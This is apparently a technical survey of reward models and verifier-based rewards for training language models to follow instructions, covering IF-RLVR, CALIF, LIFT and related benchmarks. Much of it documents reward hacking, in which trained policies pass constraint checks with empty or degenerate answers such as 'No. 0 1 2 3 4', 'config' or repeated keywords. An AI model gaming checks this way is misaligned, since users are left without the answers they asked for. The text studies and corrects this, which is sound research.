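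Rescaling can't help if the policy almost always writes the same kind of response. At $p = 0.99$, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 25 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$, and most small batches of responses contain no failures. Tests like PPE are designed to drop prompts on which nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail, so they don't reveal this problem.

Because $p$ depends on the policy, the same reward model can be a good teacher for one policy and a poor one for another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves this and shows it in experiments. This dependence might contribute to the weak PPO results of the Llama-based reward models, but Malik and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Low reward variance can't explain Frick and colleagues' results, because they used DPO, which uses the reward model only to choose pairs and ignores the size of the reward gap within each pair.

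### Accuracy changes as the policy changes

A direct test measures a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses, while training keeps producing new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains how this can make the reward model less accurate. Developers often train a reward model on pairs of responses written by the starting policy. The reward model can't fit human judgment everywhere, so it fits best on responses like those. PPO then moves the policy toward other responses, where the fit is worse. Collecting more pairs from the starting policy would not solve the problem.

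Their remedy is to retrain the reward model during PPO on the same labeled pairs but with new weights. Each pair's weight depends on how likely the current policy is to write the two responses, relative to the starting policy:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{chosen})\;\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen})\;\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected})}$$

If the current policy is twice as likely to write each response, the pair counts four times as much. Without any new labels, this weighting produced better policies than standard PPO on a summarization task and a chatbot task. So a reward model's accuracy at the start of training, on constraints or anything else, may not last until the end.

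### Errors that do little harm

Ranking accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes slow training down, some make almost no difference, and a few speed it up. They analyze a simplified policy in which the tendency to give a response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward, and $V$ the policy's average reward. A response gains ground only if its reward is above average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

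Take the request to explain a drug's side effects in at most 100 words, with a policy that writes three kinds of response:

| Response | Probability | True reward | Rate of change | Rate if the long answer gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, within the limit | 1% | 1 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Accurate, too long | 20% | 0.8 | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| Inaccurate | 79% | −1 | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With the true rewards, the long answer gains almost 18 times as fast as the best one because the policy already writes it more often. The policy can then spend a long time writing long answers. If the reward model wrongly scores the long answer as low as an inaccurate one, the policy moves directly toward the best answer. A ranking test would penalize that reward model for failing to prefer the accurate long answer to the inaccurate one. The effect is weaker when the mediocre response and the best one have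 much in common, as two accurate explanations would.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to derive a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average reward on that prompt, since such responses are unlikely to become more probable during training. Suppose a reward model gives the better response 0.2 and the worse one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as an error if the policy's average reward is 0.1, but not if it is 0.5.

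They tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" rewards in place of human judgment. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The 13 reward models had a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, so a restricted range does not obviously explain the weak correlations. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's examples predicted the improvement markedly less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

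Since ArmoRM is poor at judging constraints, these correlations are weak evidence about constraint following in particular. In another experiment in the same paper, Shang and colleagues tested constraint following directly, using verifiers instead of a reward model. They added two IFBench constraints to each prompt and trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

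The partial-credit reward ranks responses perfectly by the number of constraints they satisfy. Yet when one constraint was much easier for the model than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easy one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In other such cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a developer can't choose between them from the initial pass rates alone. When the two constraints were about equally hard at the start, both rewards usually worked.

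## Responses that satisfy the constraint and leave the request unanswered

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro an IFBench prompt that combined a request with a constraint to include exactly five numbers. The model responded with "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and nothing more, and the verifier passed it because it contained five numbers. The model was clearly able to answer the request, since it wrote a full explanation when given the request without the constraint. Three judge models rated that explanation 9.33 out of 10 on average and the five-number response 2.00.

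To find out how common this is, Yoon and colleagues measured constraint satisfaction and response quality for several frontier models on IFBench. Constraint satisfaction is the share of prompts on which the response passes the verifiers under loose scoring. Response quality is how well the response answers the request. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated it from 1 to 10 after seeing the request without the constraint. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to have lower response quality. All the models tested on the requests without constraints answered them well, so the lower quality was not due to weaker models. Adding the constraints lowered quality most in the models with the highest constraint satisfaction.

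Some of this loss is unavoidable. Three of IFBench's 58 constraint types tell the model to copy part of the prompt instead of answering it, and a response that obeys looks like a bad answer to a judge model that sees only the request. If all types are about equally common, a model that went from failing these prompts to passing them would lose about 0.4 points of average quality. The models also differ in size, training data and much else, so the comparison can't show that training on constraints caused the poor answers.

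The problem affects public rankings. Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis rates instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone. A response of "No. 0 1 2 3 4," therefore counts as much as a full answer containing five numbers.

### Training on the verifier's result

A developer can also use verifiers to train a policy. Pyatkin and colleagues call their version of this IF-RLVR, for instruction-following reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works as follows:

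1. Take a request from a public set of training prompts and attach one to six constraints. These come from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 new types that do not appear in IFBench.
2. Have the policy write 16 responses to the prompt.
3. Run the verifier for each constraint on each response and add up the results.
4. Use GRPO to make the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt with $n$ constraints is

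$$V(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(y)$$

where $v_i(y)$ is 1 if the response passes the verifier for constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is a weight. With weights of 1, a response that meets four of five constraints earns 4. The request does not appear anywhere in the formula.

Pyatkin and colleagues applied this to an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy that had already been through DPO:

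| | Before | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat prompts, graded by a judge model) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (hard reasoning problems) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

They describe the harm to other benchmarks as slight, which is fair for the last three rows. But the policy lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval win rate, so the damage extended to prompts without added constraints.

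A second policy did well on constraint benchmarks but was evidently not much use as an assistant. Pyatkin and colleagues ran IF-RLVR on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had never been trained as a chat assistant. It reached 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, ahead of most leading models of the time. However, its AlpacaEval win rate was 1.1%, and it solved 15.3% of the GSM8K problems. They attribute these low scores to the missing chat training.

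In their other experiments, training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out constraints on capital letters or format had little effect. A policy trained with DPO on pairs built from the same prompts and verifiers scored 79.7 on IFEval, compared with 89.7 for GRPO.

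One likely reason for that gap is that DPO learned from responses other models had already written, whereas GRPO reinforces any passing response the policy produces, including shortcuts. One training prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained policy's response consists of those five words in bold, repeated over and over.

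The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the prompts with the constraints removed. On both IFEval and IFBench, GPT-4.1 rated the policy's responses from before IF-RLVR higher than those from after it.

### Why empty responses win

The verifiers give a full answer and an empty one the same reward if both pass, but training favors the empty one because attempts at a full answer fail more often. One IFBench constraint forbids using any word more than five times, and a 300-word explanation can easily break that rule with the word "the". If 40% of full answers pass, their average reward is 0.4, while one-word responses, which can't break the rule, average 1, so GRPO moves the policy toward one-word responses.

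Results from Yoon and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained five policies with IF-RLVR: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and the Tulu policy. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Satisfaction rose most and quality fell most for constraints on individual words, which were the hardest type before training. Responses to prompts with these constraints also became much shorter.

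In one example, the request is to explain a short piece of Python code, and the constraint is that no word may be used more than five times. Before IF-RLVR training, the policy gave an explanation that passed the verifier and scored 7 out of 10 for quality. After training, its whole response was "config", which also passed but scored 1 out of 10.

Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where a policy failed the constraint before training and passed it afterward, and by 1.26 points on prompts where it passed both times. The second drop is more worrying because the policy was already satisfying the constraint and answering the request on those prompts.

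Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) counted such shortcuts in *IFDECORATOR* using trap instructions. A typical one asks for a blog post title inside double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`". The verifier checks only for the brackets, so a policy can pass by copying the example. The researchers wrote patterns to detect four kinds of shortcut: copied placeholders, lists with dummy entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. In a policy trained only on the results of programmatic checks, the share of trap instructions that produced at least one shortcut peaked at 66%. The traps were designed to elicit shortcuts, so the rate on ordinary prompts is probably lower, but the patterns can't detect a shortcut that nobody anticipated.

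### Models trained on a mixture of tasks

Developers rarely train a finished model on constraints alone. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a more typical mixture. Of about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, 30,000 had verifiable constraints, 21,000 were general chat, and the rest were mathematics and programming. A response to a constraint prompt received a reward of 1 if it passed every verifier and 0 otherwise. A judge model graded responses to chat prompts.

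Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of Olmo 3 models on IFBench, before and after this training. In all three pairs, the later model satisfied more constraints and had lower response quality. The scores in *Olmo 3* allow a comparison on ordinary chat prompts as well:

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, before reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
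| 32B, after 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| 32B, after 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| 7B, before reinforcement learning | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 |

All of these models reason in writing before they answer. AlpacaEval scores vary by about 1.2 points between runs of the same model, so the 32B model's 9.5-point loss is real, while the 7B model's small gain may be chance. Because the training data mixed constraint prompts with others, we can't tell how much of the 32B model's loss came from the constraint prompts. The 7B result shows that training on constraints need not harm ordinary chat.

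Training with rewards from constraint verifiers may harm responses to prompts with constraints, which AlpacaEval was not designed to test. In the Olmo 3 mixture, the judge model graded chat responses and the verifiers checked responses to prompts with constraints, so no response earned a reward for both answering the request well and satisfying its constraints.

### The missing term

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the verifier omits. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. A good policy should give responses that are probable given both $x$ and $c$, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts:

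$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid y, x) \times p(y \mid x)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The formula leaves out a factor that depends only on the request and the constraints. That factor is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response is best. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The first term measures whether the response satisfies the constraints. For constraints that a program can check, the probability $p(c \mid y, x)$ is 1 or 0. The second term measures how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone. IF-RLVR rewards only the first term.

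Suppose a policy could write only three responses to the request to explain a drug's side effects, and the constraint is a limit of 100 words:

| Response | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(c \mid y, x)$ | $p(y \mid x, c)$ | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation in 130 words | 0.700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation in 94 words | 0.299 | 1 | 0.997 | 1 |
| "Drug." | 0.001 | 1 | 0.003 | 1 |

Bayes' rule strongly favors the 94-word explanation. The verifier gives it the same reward as "Drug."

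The second term falls sharply in practice. Yoon and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per token that the untrained policy assigns to each response as an answer to the request alone. For Qwen3-1.7B, IF-RLVR lowered this average from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the typical probability of a token fell from about 22% to 0.3%. The Olmo 3 models also wrote less likely answers after reinforcement learning.

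If $p(y \mid x)$ describes an ideal assistant, a probable response is a good one. But researchers have to estimate it with a real language model, which may assign high probability to a fluent but false explanation.

### Repair by adding a reward model

One remedy is to reward the quality of the answer separately. Pyatkin and colleagues added a conventional reward model, trained on preferences, to the verifiers. If $V$ is the verifier reward and $S$ is the score from the reward model, the combined reward is

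$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

On a prompt with one constraint, a good answer that passes scores 2, an empty one that passes scores 0.5, and any response that fails scores 0. The incentive to answer the request well is weaker when a prompt has many constraints. With five, an empty response that meets all of them scores 4.5, while a good answer that meets three scores 4.

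| | Before training | Verifiers only | Verifiers and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The reward model prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the policy kept less than half of the IFEval gain and about a quarter of the IFBench gain. Shorter training may explain some of this, since this run had 1,100 steps and the researchers give 2,000 as typical.

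The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score over a large set of responses. The cutoff is crude because Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so a 7 could be high for one prompt and low for another. On a prompt where every response scores above 7, the reward model makes no difference.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from Nvidia, has a formula that avoids this problem by comparing each response with others to the same prompt:

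$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the response passes every verifier} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations the reward model's score is above the group average, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A passing response one standard deviation above average earns 1.73, and one the same distance below earns 1.27. The Nvidia team adopted this formula after early experiments in which using only verifiers for the reward lowered Arena-Hard scores. They explain that under that reward, a poorly written response to "write a summary within 300 words" would still earn full marks.

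They trained two reasoning models with their reward model first and then with the combined formula:

| | Before either stage | After training with the reward model | After training with the combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Arena-Hard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 |
| 8B, IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 |
| 14B, Arena-Hard | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 |
| 14B, IFEval | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 |

The reward model alone greatly improved Arena-Hard scores but made the policies much worse at following constraints. With the verifiers added, IFEval scores rose well above their original level, and Arena-Hard scores fell by only three to four points. For a third model, which can answer with or without written reasoning, the team used only the verifiers in the last stage and trained only on answers without reasoning. IFEval rose from 50.1 to 90.4, and Arena-Hard fell from 90.1 to 88.0, a smaller loss than for either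 model in the table. The team suspects that a policy is less prone to exploit the verifiers when it answers without reasoning. However, the Arena-Hard test used answers with reasoning, so its score might not reflect damage to answers without it. Because the training mode differed, this result also can't be used to estimate how much the reward model helped the other two models.

### Choosing a reward model for this job

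In this arrangement the verifiers check the constraints, so the reward model only has to distinguish good answers from bad ones among responses that have already passed. Precise IF and the IFEval part of PPE test whether a reward model can detect a broken constraint, a skill that the verifiers make unnecessary. Training with Nvidia's reward model lowered IFEval scores, so the model might well have done poorly on such a test, but the same training greatly improved answers on Arena-Hard.

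A constraint test can give the worse reward model a higher score. If one response is "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the other is a good explanation with six numbers, a test like PPE marks a reward model wrong for preferring the explanation. Such pairs are probably rare in PPE, whose responses come from 2024 chat models, but they would be common in a test that used responses from a policy trained with IF-RLVR. Precise IF is partly protected because people reviewed its sets of responses for differences in quality.

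A better test of whether a reward model notices an unanswered request would pair two responses that both satisfy the constraint, only one of which answers the request. A verifier would pass both, so the tester must again rely on people or judge models to label the pairs.

Guo and colleagues used a judge model during training to infer what the user wanted and check whether the response provided it. The policy earned a reward only if the response passed this check and met the constraints. The check reduced the rate of shortcuts on trap instructions from 14.53% to 7.60%. A policy trained without it scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any of the four trained with it, so someone comparing only IFEval scores would have chosen a policy that took more shortcuts.

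Judge models also make mistakes when they supply rewards. In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several with human experts. When Qwen3-32B assessed all the constraints in a prompt at once, it caught only 21% of the responses that broke a constraint on meaning or style. Assessing one constraint at a time raised this to 55%. Programs caught 81% of violations of the constraints they were written for. These figures cover constraints, not whether the request was answered, but a judge model this lenient might also accept weak answers.

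A developer can also train with the verifiers first and correct the resulting problems later. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) begins with verifiers alone, which brought the policy to 83.13% on IFBench, and adds a reward model in a later stage. According to the report, the later stage hardly affects instruction following, whereas the first report found losses on IFEval. The new reward model may have helped, since it is much larger and writes an assessment before it scores. But the stage also lasted only about 30 steps instead of 800 and penalized drift from the starting policy, and these changes may explain the difference instead.

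### Repair by likelihood

Yoon and colleagues wanted to restore the missing term without a reward model or a judge model. Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), estimates $p(y \mid x)$ with a frozen copy of the starting policy, which developers often keep in memory anyway to limit drift. For a response with $|y|$ tokens, the estimate is the average log-probability per token:

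$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Simply adding a bonus for high likelihood doesn't work. When the researchers tried it on Qwen3-1.7B, the policy learned to repeat itself, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. The average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than after ordinary IF-RLVR.

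CALIF therefore gives the bonus only within a range. Before training, the starting policy writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The likelihood of the first, $\ell_0$, is the bottom of the range, and the likelihood of the second, $\ell_1$, is the top. In both cases the frozen policy scores the response as an answer to the request alone. With $V$ now standing for the share of constraints passed, the reward is

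$$r = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0 \\ V + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[V > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell(y) > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[V>0]$ is 1 if the response passes at least one constraint and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. If $\ell_0$ happens to be higher than $\ell_1$, there is no bonus, and only the upper limit applies.

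Suppose the range for a prompt with one constraint runs from −1.5 to −0.9:

| Response | Likelihood $\ell(y)$ | Verifier | CALIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "config" | −6.0 | pass | 1 |
| Explanation that meets the constraint | −1.2 | pass | 1.1 |
| Explanation that breaks the constraint | −1.2 | fail | 0 |
| One phrase repeated many times | −0.5 | pass | 0 |

Even a 0.1 difference in reward can affect training, because GRPO in its standard form divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If all eight responses in a group pass and four of them earn the bonus, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1, the same as if half had passed and half had failed. This may be why every bonus the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 1.0, preserved quality.

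Averaged over the five policies, the results were:

| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept response quality at its original level and retained 43% of IF-RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction. Losing the rest of that gain doesn't entirely hurt users, since some of IF-RLVR's extra passes were responses like "config", which satisfy the constraint but don't answer the request. In 1,500 direct comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol chose CALIF's response 1,065 times and IF-RLVR's 222 times, with 213 ties.

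Both the lower and upper limits of the range were necessary. With both, Qwen3-1.7B scored 4.01 for quality. Without the lower limit, it scored 2.16, the same as under IF-RLVR. Without the upper limit, responses became longer and quality fell to 3.51.

A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not achieve the same thing. The penalty had to be 50 times its usual size to bring quality back to 3.98, and by then constraint satisfaction had risen only from 22.22 to 23.00. Such a penalty keeps the policy close to all its starting behavior, including its failures to follow constraints. Guo and colleagues likewise found that a drift penalty did not prevent shortcuts.

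The researchers also compared CALIF with rewards from judge models. On the Tulu policy, a bonus based on a 30-billion-parameter judge model gave slightly better quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89 against 29.78). The judge model had an advantage on quality because it was given the same grading instructions in training as GPT-5.6 Sol in the final test. Pyatkin and colleagues trained under different conditions, but their combined reward brought the same starting policy to about the same IFBench score, 30. CALIF takes less compute than either alternative because it needs at most one extra pass of the frozen policy over each response.

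CALIF's weakness is that it treats the starting policy's habits as the standard for a good answer. Qwen3-1.7B's quality was about 4 out of 10 before training, and CALIF kept it there. The range may also be unfair to responses that follow a strange constraint. If the starting policy ignored an instruction to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet, it probably wrote a normal, high-probability answer, so the bottom of the range is high. A response that obeys the instruction will have unusual wording and may earn no bonus.

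### How well these results hold up

Judge models produced all the quality scores in these experiments. The frontier comparison averaged scores from three judges, but the main training experiments used only GPT-5.6 Sol, and Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings. The grading instructions list depth and creativity among the criteria, which favors long responses. IF-RLVR cut Qwen3-1.7B's average response from 485 tokens to 152, so part of the model's lower score may reflect brevity that some users would welcome. Users would not want "config" as an explanation, but the average doesn't show how many responses were that bad and how many were just short.

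The judge models also did not have the constraints, so they may have marked down awkward wording that a constraint required. The CALIF results suggest this effect is small. On prompts that a policy failed before CALIF training and passed afterward, quality fell by only 0.28 points, compared with 2.05 under IF-RLVR. The two figures cover different prompts, though, and CALIF probably learned the easier constraints.

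Tests with more specific questions show the same pattern. One part of ComplexBench, a benchmark graded by rubric, measures whether answers are useful and factually correct. IF-RLVR lowered all five policies' scores on this part by 0.7 to 10.2 points, while CALIF changed them by less than one point. Across three such benchmarks, CALIF improved 40 of 45 scores and IF-RLVR improved 14.

Zeng and colleagues trained four policies using only constraints that programs can check, then tested them on CFBench and FollowBench, which include constraints on content and style. All four improved on both. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 44 to 49 on CFBench and from 61.4 to 69.0 on FollowBench. An empty response would fail many of those constraints, so these policies can't have given empty responses very often. By contrast, Yoon and colleagues found that, for four of their five policies, IF-RLVR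 lowered the share of FollowBench responses that met every constraint.

The amount and kind of training may explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues used about 4,900 prompts with checkable constraints. Yoon and colleagues used 95,000, most of them four times, and their constraints include a ban on using any word twice, which is nearly impossible to obey in a long answer. If so, moderate training on reasonable constraints might be harmless or even helpful, but neither group varied the amount or kind of training to find out.

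The policies in the CALIF experiments had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. More capable policies may need shortcuts less often, because they can often write a full answer that also meets the constraint. After IF-RLVR, Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning improved on none of its nine rubric scores, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning improved on six. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is far more capable than either, still returned five numbers instead of an explanation.

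## Tests that grade the answer as well as the constraints

The verifier that passed "No. 0 1 2 3 4" could not penalize the missing explanation. Three newer tests are meant to grade the answer as well. LIFT adds content requirements to a document outline, AdvancedIF has experts write criteria for each prompt, and ComplexIF scores format and meaning on separate sets of tasks. All three use judge models for whatever a program can't check, which brings back some of the problems that led Zhou and colleagues to use programs.

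### Constraints tied to sections of a document

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) ask a model to draft a document on a given topic. Most tasks supply an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. In a task on the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must explain the tournament's origins, be in German, and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. A program checks the language and counts the uses of "tournament". A judge model reads only that section and decides whether it explains the origins.

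For tasks with an outline, the score is

$$0.1 \times (\text{share of outline checks passed}) + 0.9 \times (\text{share of other constraints met})$$

According to the LIFT paper, a response with perfect formatting and no meaningful content scores close to zero. The formula gives a higher score, because the "other constraints" include those checked by programs, and LIFT's settings allow at least as many of these per section as judged ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a response that reproduces the outline and passes every program but ignores the required content scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, while on IFBench it would get full marks.

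LIFT-Bench has 784 tasks, which a language model generated from Wikipedia topics. Some are "flat", meaning they have no outline and every constraint applies to the whole response, as in IFBench.

| | Tasks with an outline | Flat tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

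The strong models do worse on flat tasks, even though these have far fewer constraints. GPT-5 nano does better on flat tasks and ties with GPT-5.5 there, so ranking models on flat tasks alone would miss a large difference between the two.

### Training with content in the reward

Goldstein and colleagues also generated 34,258 training tasks, called LIFT-Train, and used the same score as the reward. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks and another on IFTrain, the verifiable training constraints that accompany IFBench. After 180 steps of GRPO, the scores were:

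| | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each policy improved most on tests that resemble its training data. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench resemble neither training set, so they allow a fairer comparison. But scores on both tests have a standard error of roughly one point, so LIFT-Train's gains of 0.9 and 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

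The responses are better evidence. With IFTrain, the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The policy responded only with "China" and earned full marks. By step 390, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. With LIFT-Train, no response did, and the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words.

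The tasks account for part of this difference. LIFT prompts ask for whole documents, and a response that passes only the programmatic checks can't reach 0.8 if its score stops near 0.55. Counting short, high-scoring responses therefore can't reveal a policy that earns about half the score by stuffing its text with keywords. But the LIFT-trained policy averaged 82.2 on LIFT-Bench, so the judge must have marked many of the judged constraints as satisfied too.

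As a control, the researchers trained a policy only on flat LIFT tasks, whose prompts have the same form as IFTrain's. Its responses didn't shrink either. The flat LIFT tasks still involve writing documents on encyclopedia topics, while IFTrain's prompts come from real chats, so the content grade is the most likely explanation for the steady length but not the only possible one.

A reward can also take the answer into account without scoring each part of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Beam's developer, Reflection, describes a reward like the one Guo and colleagues used, which requires a response to pass the verifier and a judge model to find that it genuinely addressed the request. Reflection reports a 24.7% gain on IFBench from instruction-following training that included this reward. That figure can't show whether the judge's check worked, because IFBench doesn't test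 whether a response addresses the request.

### Criteria written by experts

A language model writes the requirements in LIFT, whereas human experts wrote both the prompts and the criteria for *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,645 conversations: 402 single messages, 736 conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and 507 with a system prompt. The average number of criteria ranges from about six to ten across these groups. A judge model, o3-mini, checks each criterion, and a response passes only if it meets them all. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, 77.9%. The researchers deliberately avoided prompts that also test skills such as factual accuracy, so a model with a high score may still make things up.

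For training, they built a rubric verifier, a judge model trained on experts' grading. They started with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and trained it to imitate experts' verdicts and written justifications on about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, rewarding the model for the share of criteria on which it agreed with the expert. Its F1 score, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. The benchmark's own judge, o3-mini, scored 0.723.

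The researchers then trained another copy of Llama 4 Maverick as the policy and compared all-or-nothing rewards with partial credit, as Shang and colleagues did with IFBench constraints. All-or-nothing training raised the average AdvancedIF score from 51.4 to 58.1, while partial credit raised it to only 53.6. One likely reason is that the benchmark also scores responses all-or-nothing. The researchers add that partial credit may expose the policy to more of the judge's errors on individual criteria.

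The detailed results are odd and could contain a misprint. With partial credit, the score on single messages fell from 60.7 to 49.8, while the score on instructions carried over from earlier turns rose from 51.0 to 64.4, well above the all-or-nothing result of 56.4. Reflection also found that all-or-nothing rewards produced complete successes more often, on prompts with about 22 criteria each, so this table isn't the only evidence for the overall conclusion.

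Partial credit may still be necessary for weaker policies. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, wrote prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on about 900 of the prompts. Before training, the policy met 57.9% of criteria on held-out prompts. If criteria succeeded or failed independently, it would meet all 19 criteria on a typical prompt about once in 30,000 attempts, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost always be zero and the policy would have almost nothing to learn from. After training with partial credit, the policy met 73.4% of criteria, and its AdvancedIF score rose from 28.2% to 36.6%.

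This was a single training run by employees of Surge AI, the data vendor that also supplied the writers for AdvancedIF. They have a commercial interest in expert criteria, and AdvancedIF is a less independent test of their method than it seems.

### Format and meaning on separate tasks

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of grading. One part of the benchmark has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three IFBench constraints that programs check. The other has 1,471 tasks based on AdvancedIF prompts, with criteria such as tone, audience and persona. Judge models assess about four fifths of these criteria, and simple programs assess the rest.

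Format tasks have four to ten user messages. The tested model writes only the final response, which must satisfy constraints from anywhere in the conversation. The researchers kept a task only if a strong model met every requirement in at least one of eight attempts. LIFT's generator doesn't check whether a task's constraints conflict, so some tasks may be impossible to complete perfectly.

Pass rates on the format tasks fall quickly as constraints accumulate:

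| | One constraint | Three constraints | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 31.6% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 15.3% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 12.1% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 4.2% | 26% |
| Average of 14 models | 33.4% | 12.5% | 37% |

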